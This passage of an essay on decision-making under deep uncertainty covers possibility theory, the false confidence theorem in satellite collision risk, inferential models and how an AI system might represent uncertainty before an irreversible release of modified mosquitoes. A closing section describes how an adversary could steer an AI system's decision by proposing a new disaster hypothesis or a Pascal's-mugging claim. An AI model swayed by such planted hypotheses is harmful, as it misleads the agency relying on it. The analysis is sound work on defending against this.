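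A standard theorem extends this to any single choice from a finite list of options and outcomes. An option that no probabilities would make best is worse, whatever happens, than some random choice among the others. This requirement is weaker than the one subjectivists want, since it excludes some options without making the agency settle on one set of probabilities. Shackle could reject the requirement by refusing to value outcomes through lotteries, arguing that an even chance means nothing for a single toss, but he would then need another way to give the third plan its 0.45.

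## Possibility measures built from data, and the problem of false confidence

So far, the mosquito agency's degrees of possibility have come from its scientists' judgement. Statisticians can also calculate such degrees from measurements, and some prefer the results to probabilities. They object that a method for turning data into probabilities can regularly assign high confidence to a false claim, and this objection doesn't rely on bets or coherence. Their main example is a calculation that satellite operators make every day.

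### Satellite collisions and noisy data

Two objects in orbit collide if the distance between their centres at closest approach is less than their combined radius. Operators estimate this distance from tracking data, which contain errors. The standard method assumes a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the true relative position, centred on the estimate, and takes the share of the distribution within the combined radius as the probability of collision. Operators commonly consider a manoeuvre if this probability is above 1 in 10,000.

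Suppose two satellites have a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated distance of 50 metres. If the standard error in each direction is 10 metres, the probability of a collision is about 0.001 per cent. With a standard error of 35 metres it rises to 1.5 per cent, which is reasonable because less precise data make a collision harder to rule out. But with a standard error of 200 metres it falls to 0.12 per cent, and with 1,000 metres to 0.005 per cent, below the usual threshold for action. Poor tracking makes the satellites look safe here because the distribution is so wide that hardly any of it lies within the 10-metre collision radius.

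Engineers call this probability dilution. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain that the arithmetic is correct and would make sense if the satellites themselves moved at random. If two satellites are about to collide and one fires a badly controlled thruster, a stronger random push makes a miss more likely. Noise in the tracking data has no such effect, because it doesn't change the satellites' paths.

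They calculate that if the standard error is ten times the combined radius, an operator will always be at least 99.5 per cent confident of a miss, even just before a head-on collision. Acting on small probabilities helps, but less as the error grows. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.044 per cent as high risk. That threshold would catch 91 per cent of head-on collisions when the error is ten times the combined radius and 65 per cent when it is twenty times. Once the error exceeded about 34 times the combined radius, it would catch none.

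Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, point to the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a similar case. When astronomers know little about an asteroid's path, they calculate a low probability that it will hit the Earth. As they collect observations, this probability rises, sometimes alarmingly, and then usually falls again.

### The false confidence theorem

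Balch and colleagues proved that every method of this kind goes wrong for some hypotheses. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution for an unknown quantity θ, provided the distribution has a density with a finite maximum. For any true value of θ, and any numbers α and *p* between 0 and 1, there is a set A of possible values that does *not* contain the true one, but for which

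Freq{Prob(A) ≥ 1 − α} ≥ *p*

Here Prob(A) is the probability the method gives A, and Freq is the share of possible data sets in which this happens. For example, there is always a false hypothesis to which the method gives a probability of at least 99 per cent in at least 99.9 per cent of data sets.

For example, suppose a woman measures θ once, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1, and represents her uncertainty by a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, centred on her measurement. The density of this distribution is never above 0.4, so any interval of width 0.1 has a probability of at most 0.04, including the one centred on the true value. Whatever she measures, she will therefore assign a probability of at least 0.96 to the false claim that θ lies outside that interval.

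Balch and colleagues attribute false confidence to the additivity of probability. An operator with poor data should have little confidence either that the satellites will collide or that they will miss. If she uses probabilities, the two must sum to one, so a low probability of collision means a high probability of a miss. With a necessity measure, she can assign a low degree of certainty to both.

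### Whether the false hypotheses matter

The woman's mistake looks harmless, because nobody has a reason to ask about that interval. She would find almost any interval of width 0.1 improbable, and she would be right about nearly all of them. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, regrets that the original theorem proves only that affected hypotheses exist. In his 2025 review, *Possibilistic inferential models*, he answers the charge of triviality by arguing that size should not affect reliability, since a narrow hypothesis can be true and a wide one false. That is not very convincing by itself, because a narrow range seems to deserve less confidence than a wide one unless something singles it out.

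Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found the most extreme errors in quantities that combine several unknowns non-linearly. In one example, two quantities have true values of 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio is 10. An analyst measures each 100 times, with a standard deviation of 1. The average for each quantity has a standard error of 0.1, ten times the smaller quantity, so she can learn almost nothing about the ratio. Yet in more than 80 per cent of data sets, the usual method assigns a probability of 5 per cent or less to the range from 6 to 14, which includes the true ratio.

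The distance between two satellites is also a non-linear combination of their separations in different directions. If the true distance is zero, any error makes the estimated distance larger, so on average noise makes collisions look like misses and near misses look wider.

Defenders of probability can blame the prior, the operator's distribution before she sees the data. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, explain that the standard calculation assumes every relative position in an infinite plane to be equally likely beforehand, which gives a collision a prior probability of practically zero. If operators used a prior that matched how often each distance occurs, about one in a thousand of the encounters they rated at 1 in 1,000 would end in a collision. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) grants that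 false confidence disappears when the prior is genuine. The theorem would still hold for each fixed true value, but the misleading cases would be rare enough for the errors to balance out. The argument is therefore aimed at people who have no such prior and use a conventional one instead.

Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, defend the operators' practice more directly. If all we know about two cars is that both are somewhere in a large car park, they are probably not side by side, even though we have no evidence that they are far apart. Manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and can go wrong, so Hejduk and colleagues think operators should have positive evidence of danger before making one. This policy is sensible if collisions really are rare among such encounters, but the operator is then relying on that background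 frequency and should not treat the low collision probability as something she learned from tracking.

False confidence can also be avoided while keeping probabilities. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) use a probability distribution for the distance alone, derived from how the estimated distance varies between data sets. They simulated satellites with a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99, which barely collide. As the noise grew, the standard method gave a miss a higher and higher probability, while theirs gave a miss more than 95 per cent probability in only 5 per cent of data sets. For an estimated distance of 5 and a standard error of 2.5, their method gives a collision a probability of 22 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the standard method.

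But their confidence distribution is still a probability distribution, so the theorem applies to it too, and the distribution must be misleading about some other hypotheses. The analyst has to choose in advance which quantity she wants reliable conclusions about. The argument for possibility measures is that they can be reliable about every hypothesis at once.

### Building a possibility measure from data

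The statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu introduced *inferential models* in the early 2010s to get this kind of reliability. In Martin's recent versions, the result is a possibility measure, which he and his colleagues build in two steps, ranking and "validification".

Suppose the mosquito agency tests the modified insects in 16 enclosures and measures the change in the number of dragonflies, which eat mosquitoes. The average fall is 3 per cent, and its error is normally distributed with a known standard error of 2 percentage points. The unknown θ is the true average fall in enclosures of this kind.

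The ranking step uses the relative likelihood, which compares how well each value of θ fits the data with how well the best-fitting value does. If the measured average is *x*, this is

η(*x*, θ) = exp(−(*x* − θ)² / (2 × 2²))

A fall of 3 per cent gets 1, and a fall of 5 per cent gets 0.61. This puts the values in order, but it is not clear how much doubt 0.61 should express. The validification step therefore asks how often the agency would see a fit this poor, or poorer, if θ were the true value:

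π(θ) = Freq{η(*X*, θ) ≤ η(*x*, θ)}

where *X* is the average in an imagined repetition of the test. If the true fall were 5 per cent, the measured average would be at least 2 points away from it in 32 per cent of repetitions, so a fall of 5 per cent has a possibility of 0.32.

| True fall in dragonflies | Relative likelihood | Possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.32 |
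| 7% | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The last column contains two-sided p-values. The curve through all such values is the *possibility contour*. The possibility of "a fall of more than 5 per cent" is the contour's highest value over all falls larger than 5 per cent, which is 0.32, so the agency is certain to degree 0.68 that the fall is no more than 5 per cent.

The guarantee, called validity, is that the true value of θ gets a possibility of α or less in at most a fraction α of data sets. Any true hypothesis contains the true value, so its possibility is at least as high. A false hypothesis therefore reaches a necessity of 0.95 in at most 5 per cent of data sets. This holds for every hypothesis and any number of enclosures, provided the model of the errors is right.

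The same method works for the satellites. With normal errors in two dimensions, the possibility of a position is exp(−*d*²/(2*s*²)), where *d* is its distance from the estimated position and *s* is the standard error. The nearest position that would mean a collision is 40 metres from the estimate.

| Standard error | Probability of collision | Possibility of collision | Necessity of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
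| 10 m | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| 35 m | 0.015 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 200 m | 0.0012 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

As the data get worse, a collision becomes more possible and the operator's certainty of a miss disappears. She never becomes even slightly certain of a collision, because the estimated position is one that would result in a miss.

### The cost in precision

In the dragonfly test, a conventional flat prior gives a probability of 0.84 that the fall is no more than 5 per cent, but the necessity is only 0.68. An agency that had decided beforehand to ask only about large falls could have used a one-sided contour, which is also valid and gives a necessity of 0.84. With that contour, however, the agency could not rule out small falls or even large increases.

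Validity therefore doesn't single out one contour. Even a contour that gives every value of θ a possibility of 1 is valid, though it is useless. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, proposes a way to compare valid contours. In one version, the score is the length of the range of values with a possibility of at least α, averaged over all levels of α and then over possible data sets. For a normal mean, the standard contour scores about 1.6 standard errors, or 3.2 percentage points in the dragonfly test. If the agency threw away half its enclosures, its contour would still be valid but would score 4.5 points. The one-sided contour has an infinite score because its ranges never end, although it gives the sharper answer about large falls. Raner acknowledges that the comparison depends on the penalty an analyst chooses, but proves that for penalties that depend only on distance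 from the truth, no valid contour for a normal mean has a lower worst-case risk than the standard one.

Satellite operators usually manoeuvre when the probability of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. Morris and colleagues estimated that this threshold would detect 71 per cent of collisions with tracked objects for Terra, 39 per cent for the Fermi telescope and 70 per cent for NOAA 20. A rule that called for a manoeuvre whenever the possibility of a collision was above 1 in 10,000 would detect 99.99 per cent, but according to preliminary work at NASA it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. Raising the possibility threshold to 0.1 would still detect 90 per cent, more than the usual rule does for any of the three spacecraft.

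The new rule does more than trade missed collisions for false alarms. Carpenter and colleagues constructed a hit and a miss from each of 19,317 real encounters and found that rules using p-values separated hits from misses better than rules using the collision probability. Half of these cases were hits, whereas collisions are extremely rare in practice, so the test does not show how many false alarms operators would face.

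A possibility of 0.98 also doesn't mean that a collision is likely, only that the data don't exclude one. To weigh a manoeuvre against the loss of a satellite, an operator still needs to know how often such encounters end in collisions, which the contour doesn't show. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposed replacements don't go beyond theory.

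### What more data change

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian probability distribution approaches a narrow normal curve around the best estimate as data accumulate, and the choice of prior stops mattering. Martin and Jonathan Williams proved a possibilistic counterpart in 2025. As Raner summarises it, under similar conditions the contour approaches the one for a normal mean, and is as narrow as the classical limit on statistical precision allows. In this sense, validity does not require a loss of precision in large samples.

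If the agency tested 1,600 enclosures instead of 16, the standard error would fall from 2 points to 0.2. If the average fall were still 3 per cent, the values with a possibility of at least 0.05 would range from 2.6 to 3.4 per cent, instead of from −0.9 to 6.9 per cent, and a fall above 5 per cent would be practically impossible. A Bayesian would reach almost the same conclusions. The false confidence in the woman's single measurement would also matter less. With 16 enclosures, a Bayesian with a flat prior is always at least 96 per cent sure that θ lies outside a certain interval 0.2 points wide that in fact contains it. With 1,600, that interval is only 0.02 points wide.

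Contours also let someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times express what she knows, by assigning possibilities to the coin's *chance* of landing heads. Possibilities for heads and tails could not express this. If she has seen 5,000 heads, chances of 0.49 and 0.51 each have a possibility of about 0.05, so she is certain to degree 0.95 that the chance lies between them.

All of this assumes the model is right. If a hot summer affected the dragonflies in every enclosure, the errors would not be independent, and adding enclosures would narrow the contour around the wrong number. Balch and colleagues likewise assume unbiased, normal errors for satellites and leave other cases to future work. Conditions may also change after the test, for example if a new predator arrives. And θ measures only the effect on dragonflies in enclosures. However many enclosures the agency builds, the contour will contain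 no information about whether the disease will adapt (X) or something unlisted will happen (R).

### Possibility measures in machine learning

Neural networks that classify images are often confident about pictures unlike any in their training data. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) uses possibility theory to try to reduce this confidence. An ordinary classifier gives each image a list of probabilities, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The paper's network instead assigns a degree of possibility to every such list.

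In principle, Ni and colleagues rate each setting of the network's internal weights by how well it fits the training data, compared with the best setting. A list of class probabilities for an image is then as possible as the best-rated setting that would produce it. Nobody can search all the settings of a large network, so they assume that the network can change its answer for one training image without fitting the others any worse. The rating then depends only on that image's own label, and the new training rule takes about ten lines of code. The trained network produces a number for each class. The relative sizes of these numbers give the most plausible probabilities, and a low total means the image is unfamiliar.

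Ni and colleagues trained networks on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. They then tested whether the totals separated new photographs in the same classes from pictures of house numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent and a detection score on which 100 is perfect. F-EDL is a strong earlier method that also produces its estimate in a single pass. An ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

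| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 detection | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilistic network | 92.00 | 91.72 | 70.85 | 73.32 |
| F-EDL | 91.19 | 91.20 | 69.40 | 75.35 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 93.82 | 86.90 | 75.48 | 75.09 |
| Possibilistic ensemble | 93.63 | 94.73 | 74.38 | 74.31 |

The possibilistic network's lead over F-EDL in detection on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between training runs, and F-EDL did better on CIFAR-100. The possibilistic network had a clearer advantage on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far fewer images than others. Its accuracy there was 68.81 per cent, compared with 63.73 per cent for F-EDL.

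These are competitive results for a simple method, but they don't show that its degrees of possibility are reliable in Martin's sense. The detection score depends only on how the network ranks images by familiarity. The method also has a ranking step but no validification step, so a possibility of 0.05 gives no guarantee of how often the network will be wrong. Because the training formula requires each class's number to be above 1, the network cannot represent complete ignorance, and the ability to do so is one of the main attractions of possibility theory.

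Possibilistic methods are still rare in this field. Ni and colleagues cite a few others, including 2025 work on ensembles by Löhr and colleagues. Martin's review also connects inferential models to conformal prediction, which replaces an algorithm's single prediction with a set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate.

### A guarantee about repetition

Validity concerns how often a method would mislead someone who used it on many data sets. This suits satellite operators, who together face dozens of close approaches a day in low orbit. Like Shackle's insurer, they can rely on frequencies, but Shackle objected to using frequencies for a crucial decision such as the release.

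Part of the answer is that the guarantee refers to repeated measurements, and the agency can repeat its enclosure test even though it can release the mosquitoes only once. The meaning of the 0.68 therefore doesn't depend on a series of releases. But the agency has to act on the test it ran, so it must assume that a method that seldom misleads has not misled it this time. To justify this step, Martin appeals to Cournot's principle, that events with a very small probability effectively do not happen. Shackle would hardly have accepted this answer for someone facing ruin.

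Averaging over repetitions can also include situations that the agency knows it isn't in. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between an accurate instrument, with a standard error of 1, and a rough one, with a standard error of 10. It reports a range of ±4 around the measurement with the accurate instrument and ±16.4 with the rough one. The range contains the truth almost always with the accurate instrument and 90 per cent of the time with the rough one, so 95 per cent of the time overall. An agency that has used the rough instrument knows that the 95 per cent figure does not apply to its range. Balch and colleagues concede that a method can have good long-run properties and still give plainly counterintuitive answers.

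Inferential models can avoid this particular problem, because the analyst can calculate the contour using only repetitions with the same instrument. That makes the imagined series more like the actual test, but she still has to describe what is being repeated. She can't do this for R, so its possibility must still come from the scientists' judgement.

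## An AI system facing one irreversible choice

Suppose the mosquito agency asks an AI system whether to release the insects, or lets it decide. The system can read every relevant study and run millions of simulations, but the release happens only once, and the system still has to represent its uncertainty. Research on AI agents rarely considers using potential surprise, possibility theory or ranking functions to do this, so the case for or against them depends partly on that research and partly on applying the theories to a new kind of decision-maker.

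### What agents do now

Precise probabilities are the usual starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for agents that send emails, delete files or buy things. An agent should hand a decision to a person if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. The condition about irreversible actions does not depend on probability, so even an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure must ask before it deletes a file.

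That is a sensible precaution, but the person who has to approve the mosquito release will still want to know how confident the system is, and about what.

*Position* (2026), a paper on systems that coordinate several AI agents, argues that such systems should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning, maximising expected utility and gathering more information only when its expected value exceeds its cost. The language models inside them need not reason this way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models deciding whether to accept contracts chose approximately rationally, given their own stated chances of success. Models can therefore act on probabilities, but this finding doesn't show how to get a good probability for the release.

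### Whether data and computing power remove the problem

In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) argue that better prediction will not free entrepreneurs from Knightian uncertainty. They name four connected problems, which are roughly that people lack relevant facts (actor ignorance), some outcomes are not yet settled (practical indeterminism), people do things nobody has done before (agentic novelty), and rivals react to one another's reactions (competitive recursion). They think these problems create areas of "computational irreducibility", where nobody can predict a process faster than by letting it run.

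Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) answered in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, a commentary accepted before the article reached print. The term does need rethinking, because it covers several things. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024) find in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* that Knight's theory combined real indeterminism, partial knowledge and subjective beliefs. An AI system can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the last two. For example, it might discover that the genetic change can pass to another species, but it can't find out how a legislature will vote in five years if that depends on people who haven't made up their minds.

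But indeterminism alone is not an argument against probabilities. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance when a radioactive atom will decay, yet physicists give its decay a very precise probability. Of the four problems, novelty supports Shackle most strongly, because it prevents anyone from listing every possible outcome.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI from a different starting point. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, he compares the limits of AI to those of socialist planners, who could not collect the information they needed. He thinks no AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to missing data rather than randomness, and he emphasizes social interactions in particular.

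The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* recounts one of his examples, a challenge in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of detailed data to predict what would happen to families. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who ran the challenge, reported in 2020 that even the best entries were only slightly better than a simple four-variable model.

This evidence shows that some outcomes are hard to predict, which is a weaker claim than Shackle's. Sunstein's opening example is a coin flip, and someone who can't predict a coin flip can still give heads a probability of 0.5. According to The Regulatory Review, he also accepts that a powerful AI with enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system, although some ranges will never become narrow. His position therefore fits sets of probabilities better than degrees of surprise.

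### Making a unique decision less unique

The opposing argument is that an AI system has been trained on so much that almost nothing is unique to it. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, suggest that language models implicitly draw on "millions of analogs", whereas a manager has one career to learn from. They tested the models on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders and predicted which would raise more.

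| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |

The gap between the best model and the best investor was not quite significant at the usual level (p = 0.063), but the gap between the model and the managers clearly was. These models are more than a year old, so the result probably understates what AI can do now. The result weakens the view that business ventures are too unlike one another for anyone to learn from past cases. However, Shackle would have called crowdfunding projects seriable, because they are numerous, similar in form and finished within weeks, and none of them changes the conditions for all later ones.

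The system would have to decide which cases count as similar to the release. Suppose it finds 40 earlier releases of insects, 4 of which harmed other species, and 600 introductions of organisms of every kind, 12 of which did. The probability of harm (H) is 0.10 on the narrow comparison and 0.02 on the broad one. A statistical model can use the differences between the groups to choose a number in between, but the agency may not need one. If any increase in the probability of H lowers the probability that the change works (W) by the same amount, releasing has an expected utility of 0.70 on the narrow comparison and 0.78 on the broad one. Both are well above the 0.45 for holding off, so pooling can support a decision without producing a precise probability.

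Simulation is another way to create a series. In *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, Weiser and von Krogh propose that AI can help people by scanning for changes, combining ideas into new options and modelling scenarios. A million simulated releases are a divisible experiment in Shackle's sense, but the frequencies describe the simulator, not the real release. If the simulator's designers have not allowed for the disease adapting (X), X will not occur in any of the million runs.

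The developer of an AI system might also treat the system's decisions as a series, as an insurer treats its policies. Suppose a hundred agencies each use the system for one irreversible decision, with a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake each time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more agencies suffer one is tiny. If the mistakes all come from a flaw that every copy shares, there is a 1 per cent chance that all hundred agencies suffer one. Using the same system everywhere can therefore remove the protection that an insurer gets from having many policies.

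### When others respond to the decision

Precedents and simulations are least reliable where the result depends on how others react. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine competing AI systems that book restaurant tables. The systems make phantom bookings to keep their users' options open, the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Each system performs well by the standards of its training data, but its own behaviour has made those data out of date.

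Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why the system may fail if it tries to predict people's reactions. Nobody has data on how people behave around a system that has never existed. People may react to the prediction itself. The number of combinations of beliefs, goals and rules grows too fast to calculate. The researchers conclude that developers should test AI among others who adapt to it and design institutions along with it. They don't propose giving up probabilities, so drawing that conclusion from their argument goes beyond what they say.

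The problem that publishing a prediction can change the outcome has a partial solution. Suppose the agency's system publishes a probability *p* that the legislature will ban further releases. Opponents campaign harder when they think a ban is unlikely, so the true probability is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the system publishes 0.2, the true probability becomes 0.68, and if it publishes 0.8, the true probability becomes 0.32. But if it publishes 0.5, the true probability is also 0.5. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast that stays correct after publication exists whenever people's response changes smoothly with the published number.

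A forecast that stays correct once published may not exist if people's response changes abruptly with the number. If opponents campaign only when the forecast is below 0.5, and the chance of a ban is 0.8 when they campaign and 0.2 when they don't, every number the system could publish is wrong. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 would be right whatever they did. So would the statement that neither a ban nor its absence would be surprising. Vaguer forecasts are more likely to remain correct after publication, but they are less useful to the agency. In a new situation, the system may not know how people respond at all, and no choice of representation can fix that.

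### Five demands on the system

The table compares the representations on five things an agency might reasonably demand. The findings about people or AI agents come from the works named in the discussion, but the comparison comes from applying the theories.

| Demand | Precise probabilities | Surprise or possibility | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted outcomes | Need a number for the residual | Often need only a rough comparison | Often need only a rough comparison |
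| Small chances, large stakes | Can separate and add small chances | May put very different chances in one class | Can separate orders of magnitude but not add them |
| Learning | One general rule | Several rules, and weak evidence may never build up | One reversible rule, but weak evidence may not count |
| Explanation | Familiar, but can suggest false precision | Can come with a list of obstacles | Separate belief, disbelief and no opinion |
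| Manipulation | Exposed to claims about enormous stakes | Exposed to a single unsurprising rival | Exposed to a single unsurprising rival |

### Unlisted outcomes

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the risks from frontier AI include both events that people can list but whose probabilities they don't know and events that nobody has conceived of. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) likewise rejects the assumption that a decision-maker can fit every relevant concept into one complete list. When something really new appears, people may have to replace the theory they used to make the list.

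An AI system can produce a far longer list of possible outcomes than a committee can. If it uses surprise, most of the additions won't lower its belief in W, because only an outcome less surprising than the change fading out (F) would do that. But the length of the list is poor evidence of how much it leaves out.

The system's developers could get better evidence by testing it on past decisions, which can't be done with a committee that already knows the history. They could give the system only the information available at the time, ask it to list what might happen, and count how often the real outcome was not on its list. If it missed 30 outcomes out of 200, the agency would have a reason to start the residual (R) at 0.15 instead of 0.05.

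A language model may have been trained on the history too, which is why Csaszar and colleagues used projects whose results did not yet exist. The developers would need decisions made after the model's training ended, and few of these would be old enough for slow effects on an ecosystem to have appeared. Even so, a measured rate of omissions would help someone who uses probabilities at least as much as someone who uses surprise, and it would reduce one of Shackle's main advantages.

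### Small chances and large stakes

Giving up probabilities does the most harm when an unlikely outcome would be catastrophic. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 unit but might cause a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 units. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 10 units and the system should refuse. If it is one in a million, the expected loss is 0.01 units and the system should go ahead. A system that classes both chances as "barely possible" must treat both cases alike, so it will make the wrong choice in one of them.

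A defender of ranks can add more classes, since ranks have no upper limit. If each step divides the probability by ten, the two catastrophes have ranks 3 and 6. But the system then has to judge probabilities to the nearest power of ten, which is much of the work that using ranks was supposed to avoid. Ranks also don't accumulate as probabilities do, so a thousand equally unlikely routes to catastrophe would together have the same rank as one.

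A better defence is that nobody knows whether an unprecedented action has a one in a thousand or a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Showing from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The system will have no such record, so it must rely on an argument, and the argument may be wrong.

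In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how much this can matter. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the real chance is one in a hundred. The total is about 11 in a million, most of it from the possible flaw. Ranks approximate this total well. The flaw has rank 3 and a catastrophe given the flaw has rank 2, so this route has rank 5, which corresponds to one in 100,000.

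Coarse degrees therefore lose little information when the evidence is equally coarse, but they lose a great deal when engineering or physics supports finer distinctions, as it may for only some of the dangers in a decision.

Planning for the worst of a set of probabilities is not a complete solution either. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that the usual rules of this kind still average over outcomes, so they may accept a severe risk whose probability is known. Suppose an action gains 1 unit with probability 0.999 and loses 500 with probability 0.001. There is only one probability distribution to consider, and its average is about +0.5, so the system accepts. The average of the worst 1 per cent of cases, however, is about −49. The paper's method uses separate settings for the two kinds of caution, with one number for how much of the bad tail to consider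 and another for the set of probabilities.

Neither kind makes refusal automatically safe, because people keep catching the disease while the agency holds off, and avoiding one worst case may mean accepting another.

### Learning before it is too late

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that handing a decision to a person is most valuable before an agent commits itself, because each irreversible step removes ways to recover. Waiting may reveal whether the agent needs help, but the agent may take an irreversible step in the meantime. A good measure of uncertainty must therefore rise early enough for a person to take over before that step.

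This is a disadvantage of surprise and ranks when warnings are weak. Like the doctor with ten positive tests, a system that finds false alarms entirely unsurprising would disbelieve in a danger just as firmly however many warnings it saw. A system using probabilities would raise its probability of the danger with each warning.

When an agency learns with sets of probabilities and plans for the worst case, it can abandon its plan halfway through. One attempt to prevent this is infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research that applies worst-case reasoning to what its proponents call Knightian uncertainty. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps their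 value as a fixed amount in all its later calculations.

In the breeding station example, an infra-Bayesian agent would go ahead with the release as planned after learning that no insects had escaped. The agent is consistent, but it is strange that an escape it knows did not happen still affects its choice.

### Explaining the decision to people

An agent that acts despite its doubts usually doesn't report them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) criticises this because it leaves no record of what the agent didn't know or what it assumed, and no moment at which a person could have stepped in. Degrees of surprise could help to provide such a record, because they are judgements about obstacles. A system that finds harm to fish surprising can list the obstacles it sees to that harm, and a biologist can dispute any of them. A system that uses probabilities can also record its reasons, but it can state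 a probability of 0.05 without giving any.

People seem able to use such a scale, though not as the theory requires. *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) reports six experiments in which people assigned ranks of disbelief reliably, and the ranks distinguished belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. But for "A or B", people averaged the two ranks instead of taking the smaller. If the system reports rank 1 for F and rank 4 for H, someone who averages them will give "F or H" a rank of 2.5 instead of the correct 1, and will think it more surprising than F alone. The system should therefore state the ranks of important combinations itself.

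Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, think possibility theory would make AI easier to understand. Instead of giving cancer a probability of 0.73, a system could explain that cancer is very possible because it fits the scan, but not certain because the blood tests are inconclusive. They also want systems to show disagreements between experts. In their example, taken from Zadeh, one doctor is almost sure of meningitis and another of concussion, each rules out the other's diagnosis, and both give a brain tumour a degree of 0.01. Combining the doctors' opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain.

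Their solution contains a mistake. They say they take the lower of the two doctors' possibilities for each diagnosis, and report that meningitis and concussion both remain fully possible. But each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a possibility of 0, so the lower value is 0 for both. Only the tumour has a possibility above 0, at 0.01, and rescaling it to 1 would bring the paradox back. The system can avoid this by leaving the numbers as they are and reporting that no diagnosis has a possibility above 0.01, a clear sign that the doctors contradict each other.

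Some listeners object to attaching any number to an unprecedented event. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a post about discussions of AI risk, recommends making claims that people can engage with regardless of their views on Knightian uncertainty. For example, someone who doubts that unprecedented events have probabilities can engage with "We found no obstacle to the disease adapting" but not with "There is a 20 per cent chance that it will adapt".

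### Who proposes the hypotheses

An AI system may take suggestions from campaigners, companies or other AI systems, some of which will want a particular answer. Suppose the agency has found good reasons to lower the possibility of R to 0.3. The pessimistic value of releasing is then 0.5, so it releases the mosquitoes. An opponent can reverse the decision by describing a new disaster with a utility of 0 and getting the system to give it a possibility above 0.55. If the system instead maximises expected utility, scaling down the original probabilities to make room for the disaster, the opponent needs to get it to give the disaster a probability above 0.40. A possibility above 0.55 is much easier to get, since an outcome can be highly possible merely because nobody has found an obstacle to it.

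Expected utility has its own weakness if there is no limit on how bad an outcome can be. If an opponent persuades the system that there is a one in a million chance of something a million units worse than H, the expected utility of releasing falls from 0.75 to about −0.25. Philosophers call this kind of argument "Pascal's mugging". A system that uses possibility on a scale from 0 to 1 can dismiss the claim as almost impossible, and one that uses probabilities can protect itself by limiting its utilities.

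If an opponent describes the same harm in a hundred slightly different ways, a careless system could assign that harm a higher probability, but the repetition could not lower the harm's potential surprise.

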